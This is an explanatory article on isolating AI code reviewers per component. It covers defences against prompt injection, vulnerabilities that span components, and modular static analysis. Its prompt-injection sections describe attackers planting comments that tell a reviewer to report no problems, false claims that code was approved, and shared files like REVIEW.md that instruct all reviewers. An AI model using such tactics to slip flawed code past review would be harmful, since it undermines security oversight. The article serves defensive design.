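# Isolated AI code reviewers and vulnerabilities that span components

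## What is an isolated AI code reviewer, and why isolate one?

In code review, someone other than the author reads code before a project uses it. Most projects review code through pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a set of changed lines, a reviewer comments on them, and the project's maintainers merge the change or send it back. Large language models now do a good part of this reading. GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs an AI reviewer as part of its Copilot assistant, and it has done at least 60 million reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Other AI reviewers look for security holes in whole programs that are already in use.

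An isolated AI code reviewer reads one component of a program (a file, module, package or service) and nothing from the others. Reviewers are isolated for security. Much of the code a project takes in comes from strangers, who can plant text in it that manipulates the model reading it. If every component has its own reviewer, the planted text reaches only one of them. However, some vulnerabilities arise only from how two components interact, and a reviewer that sees only one component may lack the information to find them.

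### Review by language models

The AI company Anthropic sells a fairly typical system. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how opening a pull request starts a team of agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a file search or a command line. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to weed out mistakes, and rank the rest by severity. Their findings appear as comments on the pull request, and a person still decides whether to approve it. After Anthropic began using the system on its own code, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a running service's authentication, the step that establishes who is calling. The engineer responsible said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

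The same post includes a case more relevant to isolation. While reviewing a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the agents found an older bug in adjacent code. A type mismatch was wiping the cache of encryption keys at every sync. The agents found it by reading beyond the changed lines, but doing so also exposes the model to more text that somebody else wrote.

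### Prompt injection against a reviewer

A language model receives its instructions and its material as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates the two. Prompt injection exploits this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an attack in which an adversary puts instructions into the content a model processes, so that the model departs from its intended behaviour. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack that puts database commands into a form field. An attacker may want the model to misuse its tools, leak private data, waste resources or reach a wrong conclusion. When the model is a code reviewer, a wrong conclusion is often enough, because the attacker wants bad code to get a clean report.

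An attacker can put the text in a comment, a string constant, a function name, a documentation file or test data. Compilers skip comments, so a sentence planted in one doesn't change how the program runs, and a person skimming the change may mistake it for clumsy documentation. The crude version is a command, such as to report no problems in the file. A subtler version is a false claim about the code, such as that the security team has approved the function below or that another module has already validated this input. False claims are harder to filter out because honest programmers write sentences of that form all the time.

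Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are sceptical of most defences. Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee safety. An input filter doesn't either, because an attacker can fool both the filter and the model behind it. Asking a person to confirm each sensitive step works only while the person stays alert. The approach they propose assumes that attackers can fool the model, and limits what a fooled model can do. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action, and the agent's output should not be able to manipulate later agents.

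Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog commentary that shares the paper's title, states the underlying assumption more bluntly, that anyone who gets text in front of a model controls everything it does next, including its written output and tool calls. Many injections fail in practice, but this worst-case assumption is appropriate for an adversary who can keep trying. Under this assumption, having a single reviewer read an entire program is about the worst arrangement, because the reviewer reads a comment in an obscure logging package along with the payment code, and whoever wrote the comment controls the verdict on both.

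### The map-reduce pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six designs that follow from their principle. The closest to isolated code review is the LLM map-reduce pattern, which takes its name from a framework for spreading one computation over many machines. Their example is an assistant that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If one agent with full access reads all the files, a single file can instruct it to collect private documents and send them to the attacker. The pattern breaks the job up instead:

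1. A controlling program starts a separate model for each file. That model gets the question ("is this an invoice?") and the one file.
2. The model has no tools with which to do harm. It cannot send mail, run commands or go looking through other files.
3. The model answers in a fixed form, in this case yes or no. This is the "map" step.
4. A "reduce" step gathers the answers from all the files and acts on them.

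An injected model could pass the injection to the reduce step through its answer, so the paper allows two designs for that step. In one, the reduce step is an ordinary program with no language model, and its operations are robust to tampering with individual inputs. In the other, a language model with tools does the reducing, but a filter first forces every answer into a format that cannot carry instructions, such as a number. How much an attacker can still convey through a restricted answer is a separate problem.

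In code review, a component replaces the file, and the question is whether that component contains a vulnerability. The combiner, a program or model, performs the reduce step by turning the reviewers' outputs into one decision about the code.

The pattern guarantees that one document cannot affect the processing of another. In two of the paper's other case studies, a job applicant might hide a line in a résumé telling the model to ignore candidates who worked for a certain company, and a seller might write a product review telling the model to recommend a rival product. If a separate model reads each résumé or review, the model judging one never sees instructions hidden in another. Similarly, the payment code's reviewer never reads a comment in the logging package claiming that the payment code has passed an audit.

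The pattern does not stop a document from misleading its own reviewer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this tolerable in the invoice case, because a malicious file can at worst pass for an invoice, and the attacker could have achieved as much by writing a fake one. This reasoning applies poorly to code, where the review is meant to stop malicious components from passing as safe. An attacker could also try to get a component through by hiding the flaw more skilfully, but planting a sentence that misleads the reviewer is easier. Isolation therefore limits how far a successful injection spreads, but it does not protect the review of the component that carries the injection.

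In discussing an assistant that sorts files, the paper says that the design resists injection *if* the task can be decomposed, and concedes that strict decomposition may be impossible for some tasks. Work on invoices, résumés and product reviews is easy to decompose because each item can be judged on its own and the results then counted or ranked. It is much less clear whether the parts of a program can be judged separately. A UT Austin lecture slide on parallel coding agents says that "Independent bugs partition cleanly; interactions do not."

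### The dual-LLM pattern

Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. When such text needs processing, the privileged model calls a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools.

The quarantined model can either return a value in a restricted form, as in map-reduce, or have its answer stored in a named variable, which the privileged model refers to by name without seeing the contents. For example, if the task is to find an email address in a web page and write to it, the quarantined model finds the address and an ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores it as $VAR. The privileged model then issues the instruction to send a message to $VAR, and the orchestrator substitutes the real address only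 when the message goes out. Text on the page can still corrupt the address, but it cannot give the privileged model new instructions.

In code review, a privileged model could decide which components to review and what to ask about each, and could forward the findings to a person without reading them. Handling findings by name is enough to forward them, but not to work out what two of them mean together. If the privileged model reads them as free text, the quarantine no longer protects it. If a fresh quarantined model reads them, injections from both components can reach that model.

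### A document service with a missing check

For example, an online service might store documents that each belong to one user. One component, a web handler, receives requests from users' browsers. Another, a storage module, fetches documents from the database.

```python
# handler.py
def get_document(request):
    user = require_login(request)
    # storage checks that the user owns the document
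    return storage.load(request.params["doc_id"], user)

# storage.py
def load(doc_id, user):
    # callers have already checked ownership
    audit_log(user, doc_id)
    return db.query("SELECT body FROM documents WHERE id = ?", doc_id)
```

The programmer who wrote the handler checked that the user was logged in, passed along the user's identity, and expected the storage module to check ownership. The programmer who wrote the storage module used the identity for the audit log and expected callers to have checked ownership already. Neither module checks it, so any user with an account can read any document in the service by changing the number in the request.

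Neither file looks careless. The handler requires a login and passes the storage module what it would need for a check. The storage module keeps a log and builds its query in a way that prevents SQL injection. The flaw is cross-component because establishing it takes two facts, one from each file. The two comments are honest mistakes here, but an attacker who contributed to both files could have written the same comments deliberately.

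In program analysis, which establishes facts about programs from their code, a source is a place where data an attacker controls enters the program, here the document number in the request. A sink is a sensitive operation, here the database query that returns the document's text. Taint analysis tracks whether data from a source can reach a sink. In the document service it can, and it should, because users need to specify which document they want. The flaw is that nothing along the path checks whether the user owns the document.

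To follow the path, an analyst needs the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. In the example, the graph shows that `get_document` calls `load`, which is in the other file. A reviewer of the handler can see this call but not what `load` does. A reviewer of the storage module does not know which functions call `load` or what they checked beforehand.

A sound analysis misses no flaw of the kind it covers, but this usually leads it to raise false alarms, which are reports of flaws that cannot occur when the program runs. Language-model reviewers are not sound, because they are not guaranteed to report a flaw even when given every relevant line of code.

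A strict rule can push a reviewer towards soundness. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, includes a sample list of checks, one of which is that "database queries are scoped to the caller's tenant" (the customer account that the data belongs to). A reviewer that applied a similar rule per user would flag the query in `storage.py` without opening any other file, and here it would be right. But if the handler did check ownership before calling `load`, the reviewer would file the same report on the same storage module, and the report would be a false alarm. The rule gives accurate results only if everyone agrees on which component must check ownership, which is in effect a contract between the components.

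Real reviewers produce false alarms of this type. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from GitHub in which a reviewer warned of a possible crash whenever a shop item could not be found. Code in another file already handled that situation. Copilot's checking model can open files outside the proposed change, so it had grounds to drop the warning. A reviewer without access to that file would have had to let the warning stand. Isolation can therefore cause a reviewer both to miss flaws and to raise false alarms that checking another file would have prevented.

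### Sealed, summarising and focused reviewers

There are three ways to give each component its own reviewer, and they differ in what else that reviewer may read.

A *sealed reviewer* reads only its own component. This is the strict form of map-reduce. In the document service, one sealed reviewer reads `handler.py`, another reads `storage.py`, and the combiner receives their two verdicts. Text planted in the storage module can corrupt only the storage verdict. But if both reviewers trust the code comments, the combiner receives two clean reports and can't reconstruct the flaw from them.

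*Sealed reviewers that pass summaries* read just as narrowly, but each also writes a short description of its component's behaviour for use elsewhere. The storage reviewer might report on a form that `load` returns a document without checking ownership. The handler's reviewer reports that `get_document` calls `load` and doesn't check ownership either. A combiner that has both forms can find the flaw without reading any code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose something close to this for programming assistants. A quarantined model converts third-party code into a formal description of its interface, with strict limits such as method names of at most 30 characters, and the main agent sees only that description. They accept that the agent loses all natural-language explanations and examples. Willison is not sure that even 30 characters are safe, and suggests that a method named `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`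 might cause havoc (`rm -rf` deletes a directory and everything in it). A simpler risk for code review is that a storage reviewer fooled by a planted comment can fill in the form wrongly while still following the required format.

A *focused reviewer* is assigned one component but may read the rest of the program. The reviewer assigned to the handler can open `storage.py`, see that `load` checks nothing, and report the flaw. But text planted in any component can reach every reviewer that opens it.

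### How AI reviewers divide up code in 2026

Commercial reviewers are far from isolated, and if anything the trend is towards reading more. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer analyses the entire repository (the project's full store of code) to understand a change. An update described in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) also lets it read related public repositories to find code that depends on the change. This is a sensible way to catch flaws that span components, but it also means the model reads text written by more people.

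Copilot does not divide the code by component either. Pogorelec reports that it gives the same change to several reviewers, which work independently. The cheapest tier has four reviewers and publishes a comment when enough of them flag the same issue, so a bug that only one reviewer spots can go unreported. The middle tier has three reviewers and a further model that checks their findings. The most thorough tier has eight reviewers, drawn from three different models, and a further model that checks and combines their findings. GitHub argues for this approach on the grounds that different models notice different bugs. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, at $3 per review, two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best set-up with one model. This redundancy helps against oversights but less against injection, because a comment planted in the change reaches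 every reviewer, and the defence then depends on the text not misleading all the models. GitHub is also working on assigning models to different parts of a change according to the complexity of the code, which would be a first step towards dividing the review by part.

In Anthropic's product, each agent looks for a different class of issue with the full codebase as context, and a later step tests the suspected bugs against the code's actual behaviour, according to Anthropic's documentation. The agents also share a channel by design. If a project has a file named REVIEW.md, the system pastes its text into every agent's prompt as the highest-priority instruction. This is convenient for the project's owners, but whoever controls the file can instruct all the reviewers at once.

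Some searches for vulnerabilities in existing programs do divide the work by location. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says the easiest way to use agents for this is to point each one at its own codebase, file or module and run them all in parallel. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, its effort to scan open-source software. These agents are instructed where to look, so they are closer to focused reviewers than to sealed ones.

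The same document compares this method with a looser one. Anthropic gave 45 agents a set of 15 open-source projects, a shared forum and no assigned locations. Agents that ran on its Mythos Preview model found 266 vulnerabilities while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Independent agents with assigned locations found 21 in 6.5 million. This gap overstates the advantage of the forum method, because about half of its finds lay outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about as many tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. Anthropic did not report how many of the 266 depended on more than one component, so the experiment cannot show whether the assigned agents were especially likely to miss such flaws. The forum also adds a risk that these counts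 don't measure, because all 45 agents read it and text planted in one project could spread through it to the reviewers of the other 14.

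## Which vulnerabilities cannot be seen in one component?

The flaw in the document service comes from how two files interact, and a programmer could fix it by adding the ownership check to either one. In many other cross-component flaws, one line is wrong and should be fixed, but nobody can tell that it is wrong without knowing something about another component.

### Local flaws with the evidence elsewhere

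The Linux flaw listed as CVE-2025-21982 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities is an example of a local flaw. A driver function, `npcm8xx_gpio_fw()`, calls a shared kernel helper, `devm_kasprintf()`, to build a piece of text, then uses the result without checking that the call succeeded. The helper calls another function, `devm_kvasprintf()`, which returns a null pointer (a reference to nothing) when it cannot get the memory it needs. Using a null pointer usually crashes the program. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VULPO* that neither the driver function nor the helper's declaration shows that the result can be null. When they gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, only the driver function, it consistently classified the code as safe. It identified the missing check when it was also given the code of the two helpers.

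A sealed reviewer might still catch this flaw. A larger model may have learned in training that this well-known helper can return null. A strict rule that code must check every pointer it receives would also work, but such rules cause false alarms. Both remedies work less well for a project's private helper functions, which are not in any model's training data and may or may not return null.

The distinction matters for isolation because finding each kind of flaw takes a different amount of outside information. To find the driver's flaw, a reviewer needs to know only that the helper may return null. To find the document service's flaw, someone has to combine a fact from each file and then decide which file should have checked ownership. The line between the two kinds isn't sharp, because whether a flaw counts as local depends partly on whether the project has a contract. If the service's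 documentation required callers of `load` to check ownership, the handler would be wrong, and its reviewer would need only that requirement to find the flaw.

### How flaws come to span components

Flaws can span components in at least five ways, and a single flaw may involve more than one of them.

The most familiar kind is a vulnerability in which data controlled by an attacker crosses from one component into another before doing damage. FreeType, a library that draws fonts, had such a flaw (CVE-2014-9659). One function interprets the drawing instructions in a font file. Three calls later, in a different file, a line reads from an array at whatever position it receives, and a malicious font could push that position outside the array. FreeType's developers fixed the flaw by adding a bounds check to the interpreting function. *AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) uses the case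 to show why analyzing single functions falls short, because such an analysis can find where the check was missing but not the read that the check protects. An isolated reviewer of the array code would see a read without a bounds check, which is normal if callers check positions first.

Components can also make mismatched assumptions about each other. In the database server MariaDB, a short method checks whether an expression is constant. The query optimiser, which rearranges queries to run faster, uses the result when it moves a filter condition from one part of a query to another. The expression `SUM(1)` has a constant argument, but its value depends on how many rows the database adds up. The method wrongly classified such expressions as constant, the optimiser treated them that way, and the server crashed (CVE-2021-46666). The repair changed one line of the method. Li, Zhang and colleagues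 (2026) note in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* that a reader who sees only this line cannot tell whether it is harmless, because the danger comes from how the optimiser uses the result.

A Facebook engineering post describes a simpler mismatch in DuckDuckGo's Android app, though it is an ordinary bug and not a known security hole. A database method returns null when it finds no matching row, and a display method expects a non-null item. A third method passes the database method's result to the display method. The mistake is in this third method, which neither produces the null nor uses it.

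Sometimes no stated rule requires a check, and the only sign that one is missing is that similar code has it. Suppose the document service also had a deletion handler that did check ownership. Anyone who compared the two handlers would become suspicious of `get_document`. But neither handler calls the other, so a reviewer who followed the calls out of `get_document` would never reach the deletion handler. Finding this kind of evidence requires searching the whole program for code that does a similar job.

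Shared state is another source. In a data race, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory without coordinating, and at least one of them writes to it. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes the race detector in Infer, Facebook's tool for finding bugs in code without running it. The paper's opening example is a class with a counter. One method reads the counter on the main thread without taking a lock, which is safe as long as only the main thread writes to it. If a programmer adds a method that takes the lock and writes to the counter from another thread, the two methods race, even though the new method looks safe and the old one has not changed.

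Both methods in that example belong to one class, but races in the display code of Facebook's Android app were almost never confined to a single class. Two methods of one class would race on a field of another class, which they reached through a long chain of calls. The team that maintained the app's news feed therefore asked from the start for a detector that could follow such chains.

Timing can also cause security flaws. A Linux driver for sharing USB devices over a network has a function that releases the lock on whatever record its caller passes in. When the system attached devices, detached them and loaded the driver in certain orders, error-handling code called the function with no record, and the kernel crashed (CVE-2018-5814). Li, Zhang and colleagues write that the function looks correct by itself because nothing in it indicates that the record might not exist.

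A build or configuration choice can change what existing code does. Litho, Facebook's framework for scrolling displays, gained an option to compute page layouts on background threads, enabled by one flag. Programmers had written hundreds of the classes already in use assuming that layout ran on a single thread. Turning on the flag makes that assumption false without changing those classes. A reviewer who sees only one class or only the one-line change to the flag can't tell that the two conflict.

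Build settings also determine which code an analysis tool reads. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a study of how well security analysers handle a decade of C and C++ programs, includes a run of the analyser Infer on a vulnerable 2021 version of QEMU, a program that emulates computers. The run was marked as a success with a score of zero, although the original attempt had recorded no source files and logged that there was nothing to analyse. In a Linux case from 2019, Infer recorded 16 source files, but the study could not establish whether they included `floppy.c`, the file that mattered. A combiner that treats these results as verdicts could easily count them as clean reports.

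### The OpenSSL null-pointer report

One bug in the encryption library OpenSSL shows how far the evidence for a local flaw can stretch. In 2014 the Infer team sent the project 15 reports of null-pointer errors and memory leaks, and one of OpenSSL's core developers fixed them. One report concerned these lines in `apps/ca.c`, which belongs to OpenSSL's command-line tools:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
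i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The first line calls a function to get a time value in the format that certificates use, and the second reads the value's length. If the call returns null, the second line crashes. The two lines don't show whether that can happen, so the analysis has to follow the call.

Infer's trace, the list of steps that leads to the error, has 61 steps in all. The call to `X509_gmtime_adj()` takes up 36 of them and goes five procedures deep. It arrives at the function `ASN1_TIME_adj()` in another file, `crypto/asn1/a_time.c`:

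```c
ts = OPENSSL_gmtime(&t, &data);
if (ts == NULL) {
    /* record the error */
    return NULL;
}
```

This function works correctly. It requests a date and returns null to its caller if the request fails. The null is then passed back up to `apps/ca.c`, where the code doesn't check for it. The trace passes through eight procedures in six files. The fix was only a null check between the two lines in `apps/ca.c`.

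The crash would happen only if `OPENSSL_gmtime()` failed first, and the conditions for that are complicated. Infer tries to prove that the code is safe and sometimes reports the point where the proof fails. It does not work out a complete run of the program from its start to the crash. Facebook's engineers studied the report for several hours and still did not know whether it was a real bug or a false alarm.

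In similar code elsewhere in OpenSSL, programmers had put a null check after the call to `OPENSSL_gmtime()`, which suggests that they took its failure seriously. The developer's decision to fix the line is also evidence that the crash can occur, but only weak evidence, because a null check is easy to add even if it can't.

Facebook's engineers also ran the Clang Static Analyzer on the same version of OpenSSL, and it did not find the bug. As far as they knew, it could follow calls within a file but not between files, which makes it roughly a non-AI counterpart of a reviewer that can see only one file. The miss is what one would expect given that limit, but this is one bug and one tool, and the Clang analyzer reported other problems that Infer did not.

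Cases like this led the engineers to conclude that the rate of false alarms can't be measured in a large codebase that changes every day, so they instead track the share of reports that developers fix. Their statistics therefore count reports that a developer thought worth acting on, which are not quite the same as confirmed bugs.

### How common are they?

In 2017 Facebook sorted 100 recent Infer reports by whether the supporting trace stayed within one function, crossed functions within one file, or crossed files. The reports covered several bug categories, and Facebook's developers had fixed the reported bugs.

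- For null-pointer errors in Java, most of the fixed bugs crossed functions.
- In Objective-C, a larger share stayed within one function. Part of the reason is that the Infer team had written many local checks for Objective-C, based on what Facebook's developers asked for.
- For data races in Java, most crossed functions and even files. Blackshear and colleagues, citing the same survey, put the share that needed several procedures or several files at 65%.
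- Faulty pointer comparisons in Objective-C need no reasoning beyond one function. Facebook included this category for balance.

For isolated review, the 65% is probably an undercount. Facebook counted a race as lying within one function if each of two functions contained one of the two conflicting accesses, even though nobody can discover such a race without looking at both functions. The counter example above would have counted as local. On the other hand, Infer found all of these bugs, and its main selling point is that it follows calls between functions. The figures are a fair guide to how many of Infer's useful reports a function-by-function reviewer would have missed at Facebook, but a poor guide to bugs in general. The Objective-C result shows how much the proportions depend on which checks people chose to write.

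Li, Li and colleagues (2024) later counted security flaws specifically, in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*. They assembled a dataset, InterPVD, of 769 known vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ programs. For each one, they located the statements that the fix changed and the statement where the program first goes wrong. In 24.3% of cases, about 187 vulnerabilities, these were in different functions. The chain from one to the other involved 2.8 functions on average.

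This percentage overestimates cross-component flaws in one way and underestimates them in another. It overestimates them because it counts flaws that cross functions, which are smaller than components. In the paper's first example, an array error in the video library FFmpeg (CVE-2015-8662), the repair and the faulty access are in different functions of the same file, so a reviewer limited to that file could see both. Any flaw whose repair and trigger are in different files also has them in different functions, so the share that crosses files must be below 24.3%.

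It is too low because a flaw can have its repair and its trigger in one function while the evidence lies elsewhere. The OpenSSL bug would count as local here, even though its trace runs through six files. So would a large group of resource leaks, in which a program fails to release memory or some other resource. A leak has no obvious point where the program goes wrong, so Li, Li and colleagues assign the trigger to the end of the function that needs the repair, which puts both in the same function by definition.

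The result also depends on which statement counts as the trigger. Suppose a program miscalculates a buffer size in one function and writes past the end of the buffer in another. Zibaeirad and colleagues treat the size calculation as the trigger because it is the root cause, but note that a dataset may mark the later write instead. This choice could change whether a flaw is counted as lying within one function or spanning several. The trigger is also hard to find. Even with access to the repair, Zibaeirad and colleagues' tool identified the right statement for only 75.0% of the InterPVD vulnerabilities, compared with 69.8% for Li, Li and colleagues' tool.

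InterPVD covers ten types of vulnerability, chosen because public records contain many fixes for them. Most are memory and arithmetic errors, such as buffer overflows and division by zero. Missing ownership checks are not among the ten, so the count cannot show how often flaws like the one in the document service occur.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, counts the outside code that could be relevant when reviewing a function. It covers 23,904 functions from 883 projects, some vulnerable and some not. The count includes 187,170 functions that these call, 19,858 functions that call them, and 132,633 global variables, which many parts of a program can read or change. That averages about eight called functions and between five and six global variables for each function under review. Most of this code will have no bearing on whether the function is safe, and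 the totals don't measure how often it does.

The same paper offers some evidence that recognising flaws requires outside facts more often than the location of their repairs would suggest. The MariaDB and USB flaws both come from PrimeVul, a dataset limited to repairs that changed a single function, so its flaws should be especially likely to be recognisable locally. But the two flaws were hand-picked as illustrations, so they cannot show how often outside facts are needed.

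### Flaws that nobody found

Facebook's figures cover bugs that Infer reported and developers fixed, and InterPVD covers vulnerabilities that somebody discovered, published and repaired, so neither includes flaws that nobody has found. Flaws that span components are probably harder to find, in which case they make up a larger share of the undiscovered flaws than of the known ones. The size of this bias is unknown, and so is the total number of undiscovered flaws. In their InterPVD paper, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which static analysis tools missed between 47% and 80% of vulnerabilities, so the known flaws may also be a small share of the total.

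A lack of reported data races can be weak evidence that none exist. While Facebook moved its layout code to background threads, its engineers learned of only three races that the detector had missed and that reached the released app, all because of errors in the tool that they later corrected. Blackshear and colleagues write that this completely surprised them, and they warn that other races may have occurred unnoticed. Races are hard to reproduce even after someone has observed the failure. Report counts are even less informative about distributed backdoors, because the people who plant them try to prevent their discovery.

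## When does checking the parts separately prove something about the whole?

Unlike counts of known flaws, a sound analysis can show that a particular program is free of the kind of flaw it covers, because it accounts for everything the program might do. Specialists in program analysis have long looked for ways to get the same assurance by analysing a program's parts separately. They wanted to save time and memory, whereas isolated review is meant to contain planted text. Their results still apply to isolated review, because both methods must analyse each part without the code of the others.

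*Modular Static Program Analysis* (Cousot and Cousot, 2002) reports that a very imprecise whole-program analysis could then cover 1.4 million lines of code within minutes. More precise analyses needed hours or days for 120,000 lines, and the most detailed could not handle more than a few hundred. Some programs already had 30 to 40 million lines.

### A program as a system of equations

Cousot and Cousot describe a program with parts `P_1` to `P_n` by a system of equations:

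```
Y   = F(Y, X_1, ..., X_n)
X_i = F_i(Y, X_1, ..., X_n)        for i = 1, ..., n
```

`X_i` stands for the facts about part `P_i`, such as the values its variables can take, and `Y` stands for facts about the whole program. The function `F_i`, which comes from the code of `P_i`, takes the facts about everything else and returns the facts about `P_i`. `F` does the same for the whole program.

The unknowns appear on both sides, so the equations are circular. The same thing happens on a small scale in any loop, such as this one:

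```
x := 1
while x < 1000:
    x := x + 1
```

The values `x` can have at the top of the loop depend on its values at the bottom, and vice versa. An analyser can start with no values and apply the equations repeatedly until a round adds nothing new. This gives the least solution, the smallest set of facts that satisfies every equation. Here `x` is between 1 and 1000 at the top of the loop and exactly 1000 after the loop ends.

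In the document service, the relevant facts are pairs of a document and a user. The handler's equation gives the pairs it passes to `load`, which are all pairs whose user is logged in. The storage module's equation gives the pairs that reach the database query, which are whatever pairs the handler passes, because `load` does not filter them. Solving the two equations together shows that the query can run for a user who does not own the document.

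No analyser can compute such facts exactly for every program, so analysers use approximate descriptions, such as a range of numbers, and an approximate version of each function, written `F̄`. The approximation is sound if it meets this condition:

```
α(F(γ_1(X_1), ..., γ_n(X_n)))  ⊑  F̄(X_1, ..., X_n)
```

Each `γ_i` expands a description into everything it allows, and `α` turns the result back into a description. The sign `⊑` means the description on the right allows at least as much as the one on the left. Suppose an analyser describes `x` as "1 to 999", and the program adds 1. The real results run from 2 to 1000. The approximate calculation may return "2 to 1000" or even "0 to 5000", though too wide a range can cause a false alarm. It may not return "2 to 999", because leaving out a possible result can hide a flaw.

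Cousot and Cousot show that if every part's separate result covers everything that part can do, the combined result covers everything the whole program can do. A clean combined result then proves that the flaw is absent. This condition is hard to meet because what a part can do depends on the other parts. A function in C can call other functions and change global variables, and a Pascal program can even modify variables that are not visible where the change happens.

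### Simplification and symbolic summaries

Cousot and Cousot describe four basic methods for analysing parts separately, and a fifth group that combines these methods with some global analysis. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of facts about the other parts.

*Simplification* hardly separates the parts. The analyser first shortens each part's equations, for example by working out constants, then solves them all together in full context. This usually saves only a constant factor, which, according to the paper, is why the method does not scale to very large programs.

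*Symbolic analysis* names the unknown inputs to a part and describes the part's results in terms of those names. The paper's example is a Tower of Hanoi procedure that moves `n` disks from one tower to another using a third. If the towers start with `a0`, `b0` and `c0` disks, the analysis shows that they end with `a0 − n`, `b0 + n` and `c0`. It also shows that the procedure finishes only if `n` is at least 1. To analyze a call, one can substitute the caller's numbers into this summary instead of rereading the procedure.

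Summaries work best when an analyser can go through the parts in order, starting with those that depend on nothing else. If two parts depend on each other, analysers commonly treat them as one part. In a program where everything depends on everything else, this means analysing the whole program at once.

### Assuming the worst

The *worst-case method* assumes nothing about the other parts. It puts the symbol `⊤` (top), which allows every possibility, in their place:

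```
A_i  ⊒  least solution of  X_i = F_i(⊤, ⊤, ..., X_i, ..., ⊤)
```

`A_i` is the separate result for part `P_i`, and `⊒` means that it allows at least as much as the exact solution. Since `⊤` includes whatever the other parts really do, the method cannot miss a flaw of the kind it covers. All the analyses can run in parallel, and when one part changes, only that part needs to be reanalyzed before the results are combined. A strictly sealed reviewer has the same information as this method.

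For the document service, the property to check is that the query returns a document only if it belongs to the `user` named in the call. A worst-case analysis of `storage.py` assumes that callers may pass any document number with any user. Like the strict rule about database queries described earlier, it raises an alarm even if the handler checks ownership first, in which case the alarm is false. Cousot and Cousot call the method very efficient but, for this reason, often too imprecise.

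The false alarm does show that the storage module depends on its callers for protection, which is useful to know if one of the callers may come from an attacker. But most code depends on its callers in some way, and a reviewer that reported every such dependence would make the few that matter hard to find.

### Contracts

In the *contract method*, which the paper calls separate analysis with user-provided interfaces, somebody writes down what each part guarantees to the others. Call the guarantee of part `P_i` its contract, `I_i`, and let `J` be what the parts may assume about the program as a whole. The analysis of each part then uses the other parts' contracts in place of their code:

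```
A_i  ⊒  least solution of  X_i = F_i(J, I_1, ..., X_i, ..., I_n)
A_i  ⊑  I_i                        for every i
```

The second line is the essential check. It requires each part's result to stay within that part's own contract, which justifies the other parts' reliance on that contract. A similar check covers `J`. Compilers already use this method to check types. They check a procedure's body on the assumption that the arguments have the declared types, then check at every call that they do.

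Suppose the document service's contract lets callers pass a document number to `load` only if the user owns that document. The analysis of `storage.py` can assume that callers follow this rule, and it finds no problem. The analysis of `handler.py` finds that the handler breaks the contract by passing the numbers of documents the user does not own. Once somebody adds an ownership check to the handler, neither analysis finds a problem.

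In the original code, neither component guarantees what the other assumes, even though the two comments resemble a contract. A reviewer who accepts the comments as facts has skipped the second line of the method.

A contract can also cause false alarms if it assigns the duty to the wrong component. The table compares the two methods on three versions of the service.

| Where the program checks ownership | Is there a flaw? | Worst-case method | Contract: callers must check |
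|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Yes | Alarm in `storage.py` | Alarm in `handler.py` |
| In `handler.py` | No | False alarm in `storage.py` | No alarm |
| In `storage.py` | No | No alarm | False alarm in `handler.py` |

In the last row, the worst-case method does prove something about the whole. If the database query itself selects only documents that belong to `user`, the property holds whatever current or future callers do. A project could therefore make sealed reviewers' work much easier by putting each check next to the operation it protects.

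Even then, the query assumes that the `user` supplied by the handler is the person who sent the request. It compares the document's owner with that `user`, but nothing in `storage.py` shows that the assumption is true. The handler gets the identity from `require_login`, which may be in yet another component. The program therefore still needs a contract between components, although a contract about who is making the request is simpler than the earlier one about who owns which document.

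People don't have to write every contract by hand. Cousot and Cousot note that an analyser can work backwards from possible errors to find the conditions callers must meet, and forwards through the code to find what a part can guarantee. To check ownership, however, someone must first specify that returning another user's document is an error.

### Repeating the analysis in rounds

The combined methods use a global analysis to make up for what the separate ones lack. They often begin with a quick, rough pass over the whole program, for example to find which variables may refer to the same memory, and then use those results to analyse each part in more detail.

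Another approach begins with the worst case and repeats the separate analyses in rounds:

```
X_i^(k+1) = least solution of  X_i = F̄_i(Y^k, X_1^k, ..., X_i, ..., X_n^k)
```

Here `k` is the round number, and every `X_i^0` is `⊤`. Each round analyzes every part using the previous round's results for the other parts. If the document service has its ownership check in `handler.py`, the first round raises the false alarm in `storage.py`, but it also establishes that the handler passes only documents the user owns. With this fact, the second round drops the alarm. In the original service, the first round establishes no such fact, so the alarm stays.

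An analyst can stop after any round and still have a sound result, because each round starts from descriptions that allow too much and only narrows them. An ordinary whole-program analysis starts from nothing and adds possibilities, so its intermediate results may leave some out. In the rounds method, a part whose code is not yet available can stay at `⊤`.

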